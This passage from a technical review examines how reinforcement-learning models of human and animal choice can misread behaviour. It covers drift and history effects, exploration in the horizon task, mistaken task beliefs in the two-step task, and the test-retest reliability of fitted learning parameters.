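In Gupta and Brody's simulations, the correction made very different strategies look more like either repeating after wins and switching after losses, or the reverse. The International Brain Laboratory applied the correction to its wheel-task data. Before the correction, the mice seemed to repeat their choices after both wins and losses, and afterward they seemed to repeat after wins and switch after losses. Neither result can be taken at face value, since drift exaggerates repetition and the correction can create switching.

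Gupta and Brody recommend fitting the drift, modeled as a random walk, together with the history effects. In simulations, this recovered the true history effects from as few as 1,000 trials, as long as the drift was not too noisy. They also compared this joint model with the correction on data from 19 rats that judged which side had more clicks, with about 50,000 trials per rat. The correction made all the rats look alike, whereas the joint model preserved their differences and estimated more switching after errors than the raw data showed.

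The joint model includes history effects only from the previous trial, so it would probably treat a habit that builds up over 100 choices as drift. Gupta and Brody also did not test whether the correction distorts an effect that depends on how hard the last trial was. Their results weaken the evidence for Lak and colleagues' account but do not show that it is wrong.

Changing the order of trials is a stronger test, because random drift should not respond to it. Abrahamyan, Silva and colleagues did this with people in *Adaptable history biases in human perceptual decisions*. Participants adapted strongly when the new order favored the history bias they already had, and much less when it penalized that bias. So their history effects were not just drift and didn't simply follow reward.

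### Habits that need no values

Researchers can add a choice trace to a model simply to keep choice repetition from biasing the estimated learning rates, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) treat the trace as a theory of habit. In their model, a habit has no stored value, and its strength changes in the same way as a choice trace. This differs from an influential earlier view, which held that a habit is an action with a high stored value, learned gradually from reward. The model also has a separate goal-directed system that learns what each action leads to and what that outcome is worth, and a third process that controls how much influence each system has.

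The model explains the results of devaluation, the classic test for habit. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat with little training then presses less, but a heavily trained rat often keeps pressing. In the model, reward matters early because it makes the goal-directed system choose the lever, and the repeated presses then build the habit.

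Devaluation alone doesn't favor this model over stored values, because a rat that relies on a stored value would also keep pressing the lever until it had experienced that pressing led to food it no longer wanted. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to vary how often the subject chooses an option without changing what it learns about the reward.

One way to separate a choice trace from value learning is to show the outcomes of two equally good options equally often, but have the subject choose one 20 times and the other 5 times, each in its own pair. With τ = 0.1 and φ = 1.5, a subject with a trace would later pick the first option over the second 67% of the time, whereas a pure value learner would on average have no preference. But the experimenter has to impose the choices, and imposed choices may not build a habit. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that forced choices may be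 one reason they found almost no perseveration in Niv and colleagues' data. A habit formed in one pair may also not carry over to a new pair.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a free-choice task that aims to isolate the learning bias. It has four options, two that pay 2 points on average and two that pay 1. At each level, one option's payoffs vary widely and the other's are steadier. In the first phase, each good option appears with a poor one, and participants see both outcomes, so they mostly choose the good ones. In the second phase, they choose between the two good options and between the two poor ones, without feedback.

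Someone with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to the high payoffs of the good options and the low payoffs of the poor ones, so they should prefer the variable option in the good pair and the steady option in the poor pair. Someone who simply likes risk would prefer the variable option in both pairs. A learner with one learning rate and a choice trace should have no preference, because it chose both good options about equally often. So far the evidence for this design comes from simulations.

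Timing may also help separate a choice trace from a learned value. *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* found that people repeated their previous choice more after short intervals between decisions than after long ones (p = 0.004), although the effect was fairly small. If a trace fades within seconds and a learned value lasts longer, lengthening the pause between trials should weaken repetition but preserve most of the effect of reward.

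## Exploration experiments: choices made for information or at random

People who are exploring pass over the option that looks best so that they can learn about another. Suppose option A has averaged 54 points and option B 50, but the person has tried B only once, and learning more about it is worth 6 points to them. They pick B because it is worth 56 to them in total. An analyst who infers values directly from choices will conclude that the person expects more points from B, when they actually expect 4 fewer. In a maze, the same error would lead the analyst to infer a reward at the end of a corridor that a mouse entered only because it was unfamiliar.

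A learner model without a bonus for information leads to a different error. Because the analyst has already supplied the payoffs, the model can underestimate how sensitive a person is to them. Suppose the same person chooses by a softmax with β = 0.2 per point, and the less familiar option is worse by 4 points in half of the games and better by 4 in the other half. The person picks the better option 40% of the time when it is the familiar one and 88% of the time when it is the less familiar one, or 64% overall. A model with no bonus matches that 64% with β = 0.145, about a quarter below the true value.

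Directed exploration means choosing an option for the information it offers. In random exploration, a person's choices become noisier when there is something to learn, so they sometimes try the option that looks worse by chance. Pisupati and colleagues apply a version of this idea to rodent lapses.

### The horizon task

Directed exploration is hard to detect in an ordinary bandit task because people mostly choose the option they think is better, so they usually know less about the option that looks worse. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) introduced a task that separates how good an option looks from how much people know about it.

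Participants play many short games with two slot machines. In the version from *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026), the machines' average payoffs differ by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points, and individual payoffs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8. For the first four plays, the experimenters tell the participant which machine to choose. In "equal" games the participant sees two payoffs from each machine, and in "unequal" games one payoff from one machine and three from the other. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start of the game how many. This number is called the horizon.

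With six choices left, a participant can use information from the first to improve the later ones, but with only one left the information is useless. Researchers therefore compare the first free choice in long and short games, because participants have seen the same kind of evidence before that choice in both.

- **Directed exploration** is the increase, from short to long games, in how often people choose the less familiar machine in unequal games.
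- **Random exploration** is the increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average so far in equal games.

The short games matter because some people like or dislike uncertain options regardless of what they could learn. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* explains that information seeking should change with the horizon, but uncertainty seeking, which values variable outcomes for their own sake, should not.

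Wang and Wilson found both kinds of exploration in 65 students, after excluding 15 whose accuracy was not clearly above chance. On average, choices of the lower-average machine increased by 0.99 times the standard deviation of the changes across students (t = 7.99), and choices of the less familiar machine increased by 0.86 times (t = 6.92). If the changes follow a bell curve, more than three-quarters of students showed an increase on each measure.

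To express the same effects in points, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which a person chooses the right-hand machine whenever this sum is above 0:

ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n

ΔR is the right machine's average so far minus the left's. ΔI is +1 if the right machine is less familiar, −1 if the left is, and 0 if they are equally familiar. A is the information bonus, b is a side preference and n is random noise. The bonus and the size of the noise both rose with the horizon, but these effects were smaller, at 0.66 and 0.44 standard deviations.

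Other evidence suggests that directed and random exploration are separate processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how steeply people discount delayed rewards was related only to directed exploration.

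However, an increase in the bonus from short to long games doesn't prove that anyone sought information. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) found in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* that participants mostly avoided the less familiar machine in short games and were roughly indifferent to it in long ones. The increase is 5 points both for someone whose bonus rises from −5 to 0 and for someone whose bonus rises from 0 to 5. To correct an inferred preference, an analyst needs the bonus that applied when the person chose, which the difference between conditions doesn't provide.

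Witte and colleagues also checked whether exploring could help. In their own games, trying the less familiar machine on the first free choice of a long game never changed which machine looked better. In games from an earlier study, it did so 12.5% of the time and improved the participant's estimate only 9.3% of the time. People who explore in this task may therefore be following a general rule that works better elsewhere.

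### How random is random exploration?

The noise in a fitted model includes everything the model leaves out. For example, someone who gives extra weight to the latest payoff will seem erratic to an analyst who assumes they weight all payoffs equally.

To measure this, Wang and Wilson repeated games several minutes later, with the same forced plays and payoffs, without telling participants. A person whose apparent noise is a fixed response to the payoffs should make the same choice both times. A person who picks the lower-average machine at random 30% of the time should choose differently the second time in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of repeated games. The students changed their choices at a rate between those predicted by the fixed and random accounts, in both kinds of game and at both horizons.

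Wang and Wilson estimated that the payoffs determined 14% of the noise variance (95% interval 5% to 29%). This is probably too low, because in simulations their method underestimated the standard deviation of the payoff-determined noise by about a third. Correcting for that would raise the share to roughly a quarter. Some of the remaining variance may not be random either, since it includes the effect of anything that differed between the two plays, such as where the person was looking.

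Both parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion in long games. Wang and Wilson point out that giving less weight to reward would produce the same pattern, since noise and reward sensitivity trade off in their model as in the basic learner. A person with six choices left can therefore look as if they care less about points than a person with one choice left, although a point is worth the same to both.

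### Uncertainty bonuses and uncertainty-driven noise

The horizon task treats information as a category, but a chooser's uncertainty usually shrinks gradually as they see more payoffs. *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (Gershman, 2018) compared two ways uncertainty could affect choice. Let σ_A and σ_B be the person's uncertainty about each option's average payoff, in standard deviations. The cumulative bell curve, Φ, turns a number into a probability (0 gives 50% and 1 gives 84%).

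An uncertainty bonus adds γ points for each unit of uncertainty, while the choice noise s stays fixed:

P(A) = Φ( (Q_A − Q_B + γ(σ_A − σ_B)) / s )

In Thompson sampling, the person instead draws one plausible value for each option from their beliefs and picks the higher draw. The noise then depends on the total uncertainty:

P(A) = Φ( (Q_A − Q_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

The table gives the chance of choosing A when A has averaged 54 and B 50, with γ = 1.5 and s = 4.

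| Uncertainty about A and B | Uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 2 and 6 | 31% | 74% |
| 6 and 6 | 84% | 68% |

The bonus shifts the choice curve toward the less familiar option, while Thompson sampling flattens the curve. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* notes that, with two options, Thompson sampling never chooses the lower-valued one more than half the time. So if people choose B in the second row more than half the time, they must be using a bonus or have misjudged the payoffs.

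Gershman also tested a hybrid that contains both effects:

P(A) = Φ( w₁(Q_A − Q_B) + w₂(σ_A − σ_B) + w₃(Q_A − Q_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Two experiments showed signs of both directed and random exploration, and the hybrid model fitted the choices best. But none of its terms depends on how many choices remain, so it can't produce the difference between short and long games in the horizon task unless its weights change.

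It is also hard to estimate how much each term contributes to one person's behavior. The first and third terms both favor the option with the higher average, and they differ only as total uncertainty changes. When Witte and colleagues tested parameter recovery, the estimates of these two weights correlated at −0.79, so a higher estimate of one tended to come with a lower estimate of the other. In the first session, the average weight on the plain value difference, w₁, was about 0 because the uncertainty-scaled term captured the effect of value instead. Interpreting w₁ as how much someone cares about reward would have wrongly suggested that the participants didn't care at all. Witte and colleagues dropped the scaled term from later analyses.

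### Errors in the learning step

In the models so far, the person's values are exact and the noise enters at the moment of choice. Findling and colleagues (2019) let the noise enter earlier, by adding a random error ε to each update:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + ε

Random errors in learning are larger after more surprising outcomes. When Findling and colleagues fitted a model to people's choices, most choices of the lower-valued option came from these errors. The size of the errors from trial to trial was related to activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and to how much the pupils widened. They concluded that most of the variability in choice reflects the limited precision of learning rather than exploration.

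A model without learning noise will fit the resulting choices with a low inverse temperature (β). Suppose someone learns about both options on every trial with α = 0.3 and always picks the one with the higher learned value. For simplicity, let every update add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. Old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the error in the difference between the two learned values settles at a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the true difference is 0.3, the person picks the worse option 16% of the time, and a softmax fit gives a β of about 5.6, even though their real β is infinite because they never chose against their own estimates.

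The kind of noise matters for inferring values, because under the softmax a person who picks B may still believe that A is better, whereas under learning noise they pick B because they expect more from it at that moment. Choice noise affects only one trial, but a third of a learning error remains after three further updates, so learning noise can produce short runs of the same mistaken choice. An analyst could misread those runs as perseveration or a passing change of taste.

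A low inverse temperature can therefore have several causes. *Expecting the unexpected*, a 2023 review of studies of children and adolescents, notes that inverse temperature is among the parameters that differ most consistently with age. It adds that researchers can interpret the parameter as exploration or as decision noise, which are sometimes hard to tell apart.

Learning noise does not explain all changes in randomness. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* fitted both learning noise and choice noise and found that when payoffs were volatile, people's choices became noisier but their learning became less noisy. Fitting a single β would combine these opposite changes. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025) likewise found that adolescents and adults chose more randomly in a volatile environment, as an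 ideal learner would. However, their learning rates fell, while an ideal learner's would have risen.

The horizon effect is also hard to attribute to learning noise alone, because participants see the same four forced plays in short and long games. But they know the horizon in advance, so they could pay less attention in long games. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may also make more errors in long games because the best choice is harder to work out with six choices ahead.

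### Do exploration measures agree?

If people had a general tendency to explore, those who explored a lot in one task would also explore a lot in others. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five behavioral tasks and several questionnaires, which yielded 11 measures. Most of the behavioral measures were too weakly related to each other or to the questionnaires to count as measures of the same thing, and no model with a general exploration factor fitted well. But people were fairly consistent within a task. How often they switched options in a bandit task correlated at 0.51 with the same measure a month later.

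Smaller studies had found conflicting results, and Anvari and colleagues think chance explains some of the conflict. For one pair of tasks, an earlier study of 56 people found a correlation of −0.33, while a pilot by Anvari's team with 38 people found 0.44.

Those tasks differed a lot in structure, so Witte and colleagues instead compared three bandit tasks, which 175 people completed twice, six weeks apart. Estimates of directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two tasks with drifting payoffs, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between each of those tasks and the horizon task. How often people switched options, which can be measured without a model, correlated more strongly across tasks (0.36 to 0.49).

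The horizon task was the least reliable, partly because its measures are differences between two noisy estimates. Reliability between sessions was 0.30 for directed exploration and 0.11 for random exploration, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. This version also had only 80 games per session and hid earlier payoffs, so participants had to remember them. Witte and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may have made the task seem less reliable than the original.

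They then used only the long games and combined the three tasks statistically. This produced a factor for how strongly value differences drive choice, which is close to an inverse temperature. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.78 over six weeks. The evidence for a directed exploration factor was weaker, since the model with both factors worked only on the second session's data. In that model, the two factors correlated at 0.64, and neither was significantly related to questionnaires about curiosity, anxiety or depression. The value factor correlated at 0.37 with working memory, so it may partly measure how well people keep track of payoffs. By contrast, *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure* (Jach, Cools and colleagues, 2024) found that some curiosity questionnaires predicted how much people wanted information. *The non-unitary nature of information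 preference* (2023), which used a different task, found weak links at best.

Even the direction of the uncertainty effect varies. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* describes earlier findings that range from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it. In Witte and colleagues' task with four drifting options, people avoided uncertain options on average, although seeking them would have earned more. Correcting those choices with a positive uncertainty bonus from another study would make the inferred values worse, because people chose uncertain options less than their expected payoffs warranted. The bonus has to be estimated from the same people, in the same task and under the same horizon.

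## Instruction experiments: what participants believe the task to be

In the horizon task, the experimenters tell participants how many choices they have left. In many learning experiments, participants have to work out more for themselves, and the fitted model assumes they have done so correctly. The basic learner keeps one value for each option the experimenter defined, so it assumes that the participant sees the same options, distinguishes the same situations and has the same idea of how rewards arise. Together, these make up the participant's task representation. If this representation differs from the experimenter's, the fit still returns a learning rate and an inverse temperature, but they describe someone learning a different task from the one the participant is doing.

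### The two-step task

The best-studied case is the two-step, or two-stage, task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed it to separate two ways of choosing (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, each trial begins with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time (a rare transition). On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more options, whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

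Venditto and colleagues' rats showed both model-free and model-based choice. After a win that follows a rare transition, a model-free learner repeats its first choice, while a model-based learner, or planner, switches to the symbol that usually leads to the winning screen. Psychologists often call model-free choice habitual, although it depends on reward, unlike the choices of the habit learner in Collins's memory experiments.

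Daw and colleagues found that both planning and model-free learning influence people's choices. The usual analysis therefore uses a hybrid model, which mixes the values computed by a planner and a model-free learner. The planning weight runs from 0 for a pure model-free learner to 1 for a pure planner.

### Planners who misunderstand the task

The hybrid model's planner uses a correct model of the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), a conference poster, simulated people who only plan but hold a mistaken belief about the task. One type learned a lot from common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and little from rare ones (0.2), as someone might who dismissed rare transitions as flukes. Another type believed that one of the first-stage symbols was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next.

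*Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler version of the task, in which the effect is easy to calculate. The participant presses up or down, and a circle lights up on the left or right. Up usually leads to the left circle and down to the right one, but on 20% of trials a rare transition leads to the other circle. The participant presses the lit circle and may get a coin. Suppose both circles start with a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and β is 5. The table gives the chance that someone who has just pressed up will press up again.

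| Transition and outcome | Model-free learner | Planner | Planner who learns little from rare transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, coin | 78% | 68% | 77% |
| Common, no coin | 22% | 32% | 23% |
| Rare, coin | 78% | 32% | 43% |
| Rare, no coin | 22% | 68% | 57% |

Averaged over the two kinds of transition, the correct planner repeats 50% of the time with or without a coin. The mistaken planner repeats 60% of the time after a coin and 40% after none, which looks like model-free learning. A hybrid model with a planning weight of 0.74 and a β of 6.8 gives exactly the probabilities in the last column, so an analyst would conclude that about a quarter of the mistaken planner's control was model-free.

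Believing that a symbol is unlucky has a similar effect. Someone who thinks that up is unlucky mostly presses down. If the value of the right circle then rises, the preference for down rises by 0.7 of the increase. If the value of the left circle rises after a rare transition, the preference for down falls by only 0.2 of the increase. Coins therefore strengthen the preference for the last press on average, even though the person is planning throughout.

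The opposite mistake is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that under some conditions purely model-free learners produce the pattern that researchers take as the mark of planning. This can happen when payoffs are stable. Suppose the left circle pays 80% of the time and the right 20%, and a person presses up and down equally often. Of the trials that end in a coin after a common transition, or no coin after a rare one, 80% will be trials where the person pressed up, the better choice. A model-free learner who has started to prefer up will therefore tend to repeat their choice more often after these two outcomes, as a planner would. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues guarded against this by adding a term for whether the last choice was the better one.

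### Do better instructions remove the mixture?

Feher da Silva and Hare came to study mistaken beliefs by accident. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of their 2020 paper, they were using a two-stage task to study habits when they found negative effects of reward, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. One version of the story used magic carpets and the other used spaceships. Both kept the transition and reward probabilities of the original task.

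| Group | Participants | Median planning weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original study by Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| Replication in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 |

In the 2018 poster, the interaction between reward and transition, the usual sign of planning, was 5.9 times larger with either story than in the replication. By the time of the 2020 paper, Feher da Silva and Hare thought that the new instructions had eliminated all evidence of model-free learning. They also reanalyzed published data and concluded that people often form incorrect models of the task.

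The difference in weights is large, but the story groups were small and were compared with people in other studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to one set of instructions or the other. In a preprint, Luna and Luque repeated the magic carpet experiment with 59 students and again found a mixture. Their students' average planning weight was 0.25 lower than the original carpet group's (95% interval 0.09 to 0.41). Excluding the six students who failed any question about the instructions made no meaningful difference.

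Another 59 students did the same task, but each option stayed in the same place on the screen and so always needed the same key. Reward had a somewhat larger direct effect on their choices. Luna and Luque take this as a sign that the model-free part of the pattern reflects learned links between a stimulus and a movement. The evidence is weak, because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) and the planning weight hardly changed.

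Better instructions probably increase planning, but they probably don't make everyone a pure planner. The replication doesn't establish what the remaining mixture consists of, because a person can answer every question about the rules correctly and still learn less from a rare transition than they should. Clinical researchers still interpret the pattern as two systems at work. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports an average planning weight of 0.63 as a mixture of the two. Its simulations recovered the weight well (a correlation of 0.82), but only for simulated people who followed the hybrid model, not for planners with mistaken beliefs.

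### Before and after an explanation

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues took the opposite approach, at first telling 204 people in Lisbon and New York only that the arrow keys worked and that a coin on the screen meant money. Of these, 109 were healthy, 46 had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 49 had other mood or anxiety disorders. Each person did four sessions of 300 trials in one day, and before the fourth, most were told how the task worked.

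In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers who did the main version behaved like model-free learners. A coin made them more likely to repeat their first press, and the kind of transition had no detectable influence. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were planning, according to a test of whether adding a planner improved the fit to each person's choices. People who planned more in this version earned more coins, so they had a reason to plan. Another 20 volunteers did a slower version, to check whether haste explained the lack of planning, and only 3 of them were planning by the third session.

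Explaining the task quickly led some healthy volunteers to start planning. Of those who weren't yet planning, 21 of 41 started to after hearing how the task worked, compared with 1 of 16 who went into the fourth session without an explanation. The uninstructed group came only from Lisbon, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but instructed volunteers there did not differ from those in the other city. Explaining the structure didn't help in another version of the task, in which the link between presses and circles also reversed from time to time.

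Healthy volunteers planned more with practice but people with OCD did not, a significant difference (p = 0.015). After the explanation, planning rose about as much in people with OCD as in the healthy group. Earlier studies had found that people with OCD plan less in the original task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' results suggest that some of the difficulty may be in discovering how a task works, which a single planning weight can't distinguish from difficulty in planning. The groups may still differ after instruction, since 15 of 41 people with OCD started planning, fewer than in the healthy group.

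Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues don't think mistaken planning explains what people did at the start. Simulated planners with wrong beliefs still respond to the kind of transition, whereas these volunteers at first did not. The coins also affected choices from the first trials, before anyone could have formed an elaborate wrong theory of the task. This argument is good for the first session but weaker for the third, and for the original task, whose participants get long instructions that they may misremember.

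### Expecting reversals

The explanation also made people more likely to repeat their choices. Among the healthy volunteers, the perseveration parameter in the fitted model rose by 1.63, enough to turn an even choice into an 84% chance of repeating. This rise was much larger than in the uninstructed group (p < 0.001). Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people had learned that the better side changes only occasionally, so they stuck with a choice for a while after each change. Consistent with this, people whose perseveration rose more also tended to show a larger drop in perseveration later in a block, when the next change was due, although the correlation was modest (−0.35). The perseveration parameter may therefore partly reflect what people believe about the task, not only a fixed habit.

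Such beliefs can distort the learning rate in a much simpler task. Suppose two people play two machines, and both know that one machine pays on 80% of plays and the other on 20%. The first person believes the machines never swap payout rates, while the second believes they swap with a probability of 20% after every play. Both update by Bayes' rule and value a win at 1. Each plays machine A, wins five times in a row and then misses. The table gives each person's learning rate on three of these trials.

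| Trial | Expects no swaps | Expects frequent swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First win | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Fifth win | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Miss after five wins | 0.00 | 0.27 |

After the miss, the first person is still almost certain that A is better, while the second now puts that chance at 46% and switches. A model with a constant learning rate fits a single rate to each person. If misses after a run of wins dominate the data, that rate will be near 0 for the first person and near 0.27 for the second. They would seem to learn differently, although they use the same rule and one sentence of instruction could remove the difference.

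The fit would be more misleading for someone who believes that a machine that has just paid is "due" for a miss. Such a person tends to switch machines after a win. The basic learner can't reproduce this tendency, because a win always raises the value of the option that produced it. The best-fitting inverse temperature would probably be near 0, as if the person didn't care about winning.

### Measuring what participants believe

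Questionnaires are the most direct method, but people's answers often fail to match their behavior. In Luna and Luque's replication, 53 of 59 students answered every question correctly, yet as a group they still looked like a mixture. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues asked people about the structure before explaining it, and their answers were dissociated from how they had been choosing. Still, people who had answered correctly planned more after the explanation.

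Movements can reveal knowledge that people don't use in their choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, tracked participants' mouse movements and found that they often knew which second screen was coming but did not use this when they made their first choice. Reaction times in Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' first session showed a similar pattern. Participants pressed the second circle after about 400 milliseconds when the transition was common and 510 when it was rare, so they had begun to anticipate the usual circle but did not use this knowledge in their choices.

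Konovalov and Krajbich point out that people may not use their knowledge of the task's structure when it doesn't earn them more. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not improve accuracy in the original task. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that the environment in which 144 people trained changed how much they planned in a later test that was the same for everyone. A low planning weight can therefore mean that someone doesn't know the structure, misunderstands it, or knows it but doesn't use it.

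Researchers can also fit several candidate representations and see which predicts choices best. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three planners with mistaken beliefs, including one who thinks a first choice is unlucky, and all three predicted choices worse than the standard models. They acknowledge that their list was not exhaustive and that they did not model how people learn which situations to distinguish. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* proposes a different kind of candidate, a planner who treats a whole sequence of actions as one option. If "up, then right" is rewarded after a rare transition, this planner may repeat the whole sequence, and so press up again as a model-free learner would.

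Feher da Silva and Hare's poster reports a more targeted test. In the spaceship version, different pictures could mean the same thing, and reward affected the next choice about equally whether or not the picture changed. A model-free learner that stored values by picture should have shown a weaker effect when the picture changed. The result is evidence against that learner, but not against a model-free learner that stored values by meaning. Asking people to think aloud while they choose might reveal beliefs that no questionnaire or candidate list anticipates, but it could also change how they play.

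### The same reward and the same rule in a different task

Suppose two people choose between pictures A and B, which appear on the left or right at random. Only the picture affects reward. Both value a win at 1, with α = 0.3 and β = 3. One keeps a value for each picture, and the other, who thinks one side is lucky, keeps a value for each side. Both pick A on the left and win. If A stays on the left, each picks it again 71% of the time. If A moves to the right, the first person still picks it 71% of the time, but the second picks it 29% of the time.

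Over a whole session, the second person picks the better picture half the time. An analyst whose model has values only for pictures would estimate an inverse temperature near 0 and conclude that this person is indifferent to reward. A model with values for sides would recover the true parameters. This is possible because the pictures swap sides on some trials. If A had always appeared on the left, the two people would have behaved identically, and more data would not have helped to distinguish them.

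Inverse reinforcement learning produces a different error, in which a false belief is mistaken for a preference. For example, when both circles are worth 0.5, the planner who believes that pressing up halves the value of what follows values up at 0.25 and down at 0.5, and with β = 5 presses down 78% of the time. An analyst who assumes that this person knows the rules would infer that they dislike pressing up as much as losing a quarter of a coin. But the person cares only about coins, and would press both keys equally often if told that neither was unlucky.

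## Repeated measurement: are fitted parameters stable over time and across tasks?

A fitted learning rate or reward sensitivity describes a person, rather than their behavior in one session, only if it comes out about the same when they repeat the task. If it describes a general trait, it should also predict the same parameter in other tasks. Fitted parameters can change between sessions because people get better with practice, arrive in different moods, or revise their beliefs about the task, as when someone learns that a key they thought was unlucky isn't. Until recently, few researchers had checked whether parameters were stable over time or across tasks. In 2023, *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* could cite only a few earlier studies that had retested learning parameters.

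### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The variance between people reflects how much their typical values differ. The variance within people reflects how much one person's values change between sessions, either because the person changed or because the fit was imprecise. An ICC of 1 means each person gets the same value in every session, and an ICC of 0 means a person's value in one session doesn't help predict their value in the next.

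If two people are picked at random and values follow a bell curve, the person with the higher value in the first session will also have the higher value in the second 57% of the time when the ICC is 0.23, 67% when it is 0.52 and 86% when it is 0.9, compared with 50% by chance.

Researchers use two sets of labels for intraclass correlations (ICCs). Under Koo and Li's cut-offs, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. Under Cicchetti's more lenient cut-offs, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good, and anything higher is excellent. An ICC of 0.62 is therefore "moderate" in some papers and "good" in others.

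Some versions of the ICC measure absolute agreement, so they fall if everyone's value rises by the same amount between sessions. Others measure consistency, which such a rise doesn't affect. Consistency is enough for ranking people, but not for comparing one person before and after a treatment.

### Why strong group effects can go with poor rankings

A task can produce a very reliable group result and still rank individuals badly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) called this the reliability paradox. Suppose 100 people each do 100 trials and average 80% correct on a task where guessing gives 50%. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and chance adds an error of about 4 points to each person's score. The group average is then 60 standard errors above the guessing level, but the ICC is only 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36.

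If true accuracies instead differed by 8 points, the ICC would rise to 0.8 and the average would be only about 34 standard errors above chance. Larger differences between people make a group effect harder to detect but make it easier to rank individuals reliably. Refining a task until nearly everyone shows the effect may therefore make it worse for studying individuals.

Low reliability also weakens the observed correlations with other measures. If a learning rate truly correlates at 0.4 with a symptom, but the ICC is 0.23 for the learning rate and 0.8 for the symptom questionnaire, the expected correlation in the data is 0.17. A study would need about 265 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 47 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

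### What retesting has found

*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* retested people online on two standard tasks, a two-armed bandit with fixed payoffs and a reversal task in which the better option changes from time to time. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023), healthy adults chose among four options whose chances of a win and a loss drifted independently.

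*Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023) uses an app version of a drifting two-armed bandit in which players look for the medication that works against a virus. Players could complete up to 31 runs of 150 trials, at least two hours apart.

Two other studies, mainly about anxiety, each retested a small part of their sample. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023, *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*) had people find which of nine pictures was the target. The experimenters announced when the target changed in one task but not in the other. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023, *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*) had people choose between a safe option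 and one that gave rewards more often but sometimes also played a scream.

| Study | Task | People retested | Time between sessions | Fitting method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* | Two-armed bandit | 69 | 5 weeks | Hierarchical, sessions separate | Learning rate for wins 0.22, for losses 0.22; inverse temperature 0.42 |
| Same study | Reversal | 47 | 5 weeks | Hierarchical, sessions separate | Learning rate for wins about 0, for losses 0.56; inverse temperature 0.61 |
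| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Four-armed drifting bandit | 47 | 2 weeks | Hierarchical, sessions separate | Learning rate for rewards 0.60, for punishments 0.63; reward sensitivity 0.52; punishment sensitivity 0.45; lapse 0.01 |
| Neuser and colleagues | Drifting bandit as a game | 384 | 10 to 31 runs, at least 2 hours apart | Maximum likelihood, runs separate | Learning rate for wins 0.23, for losses 0.53; reward sensitivity 0.34 |
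| Guitart-Masip and colleagues | Unannounced target changes | 49 | About 3 days | Hidden Markov model | Expected chance of a target change 0.48; expected payoff of the target 0.24; expected chance of a miss on other pictures 0 |
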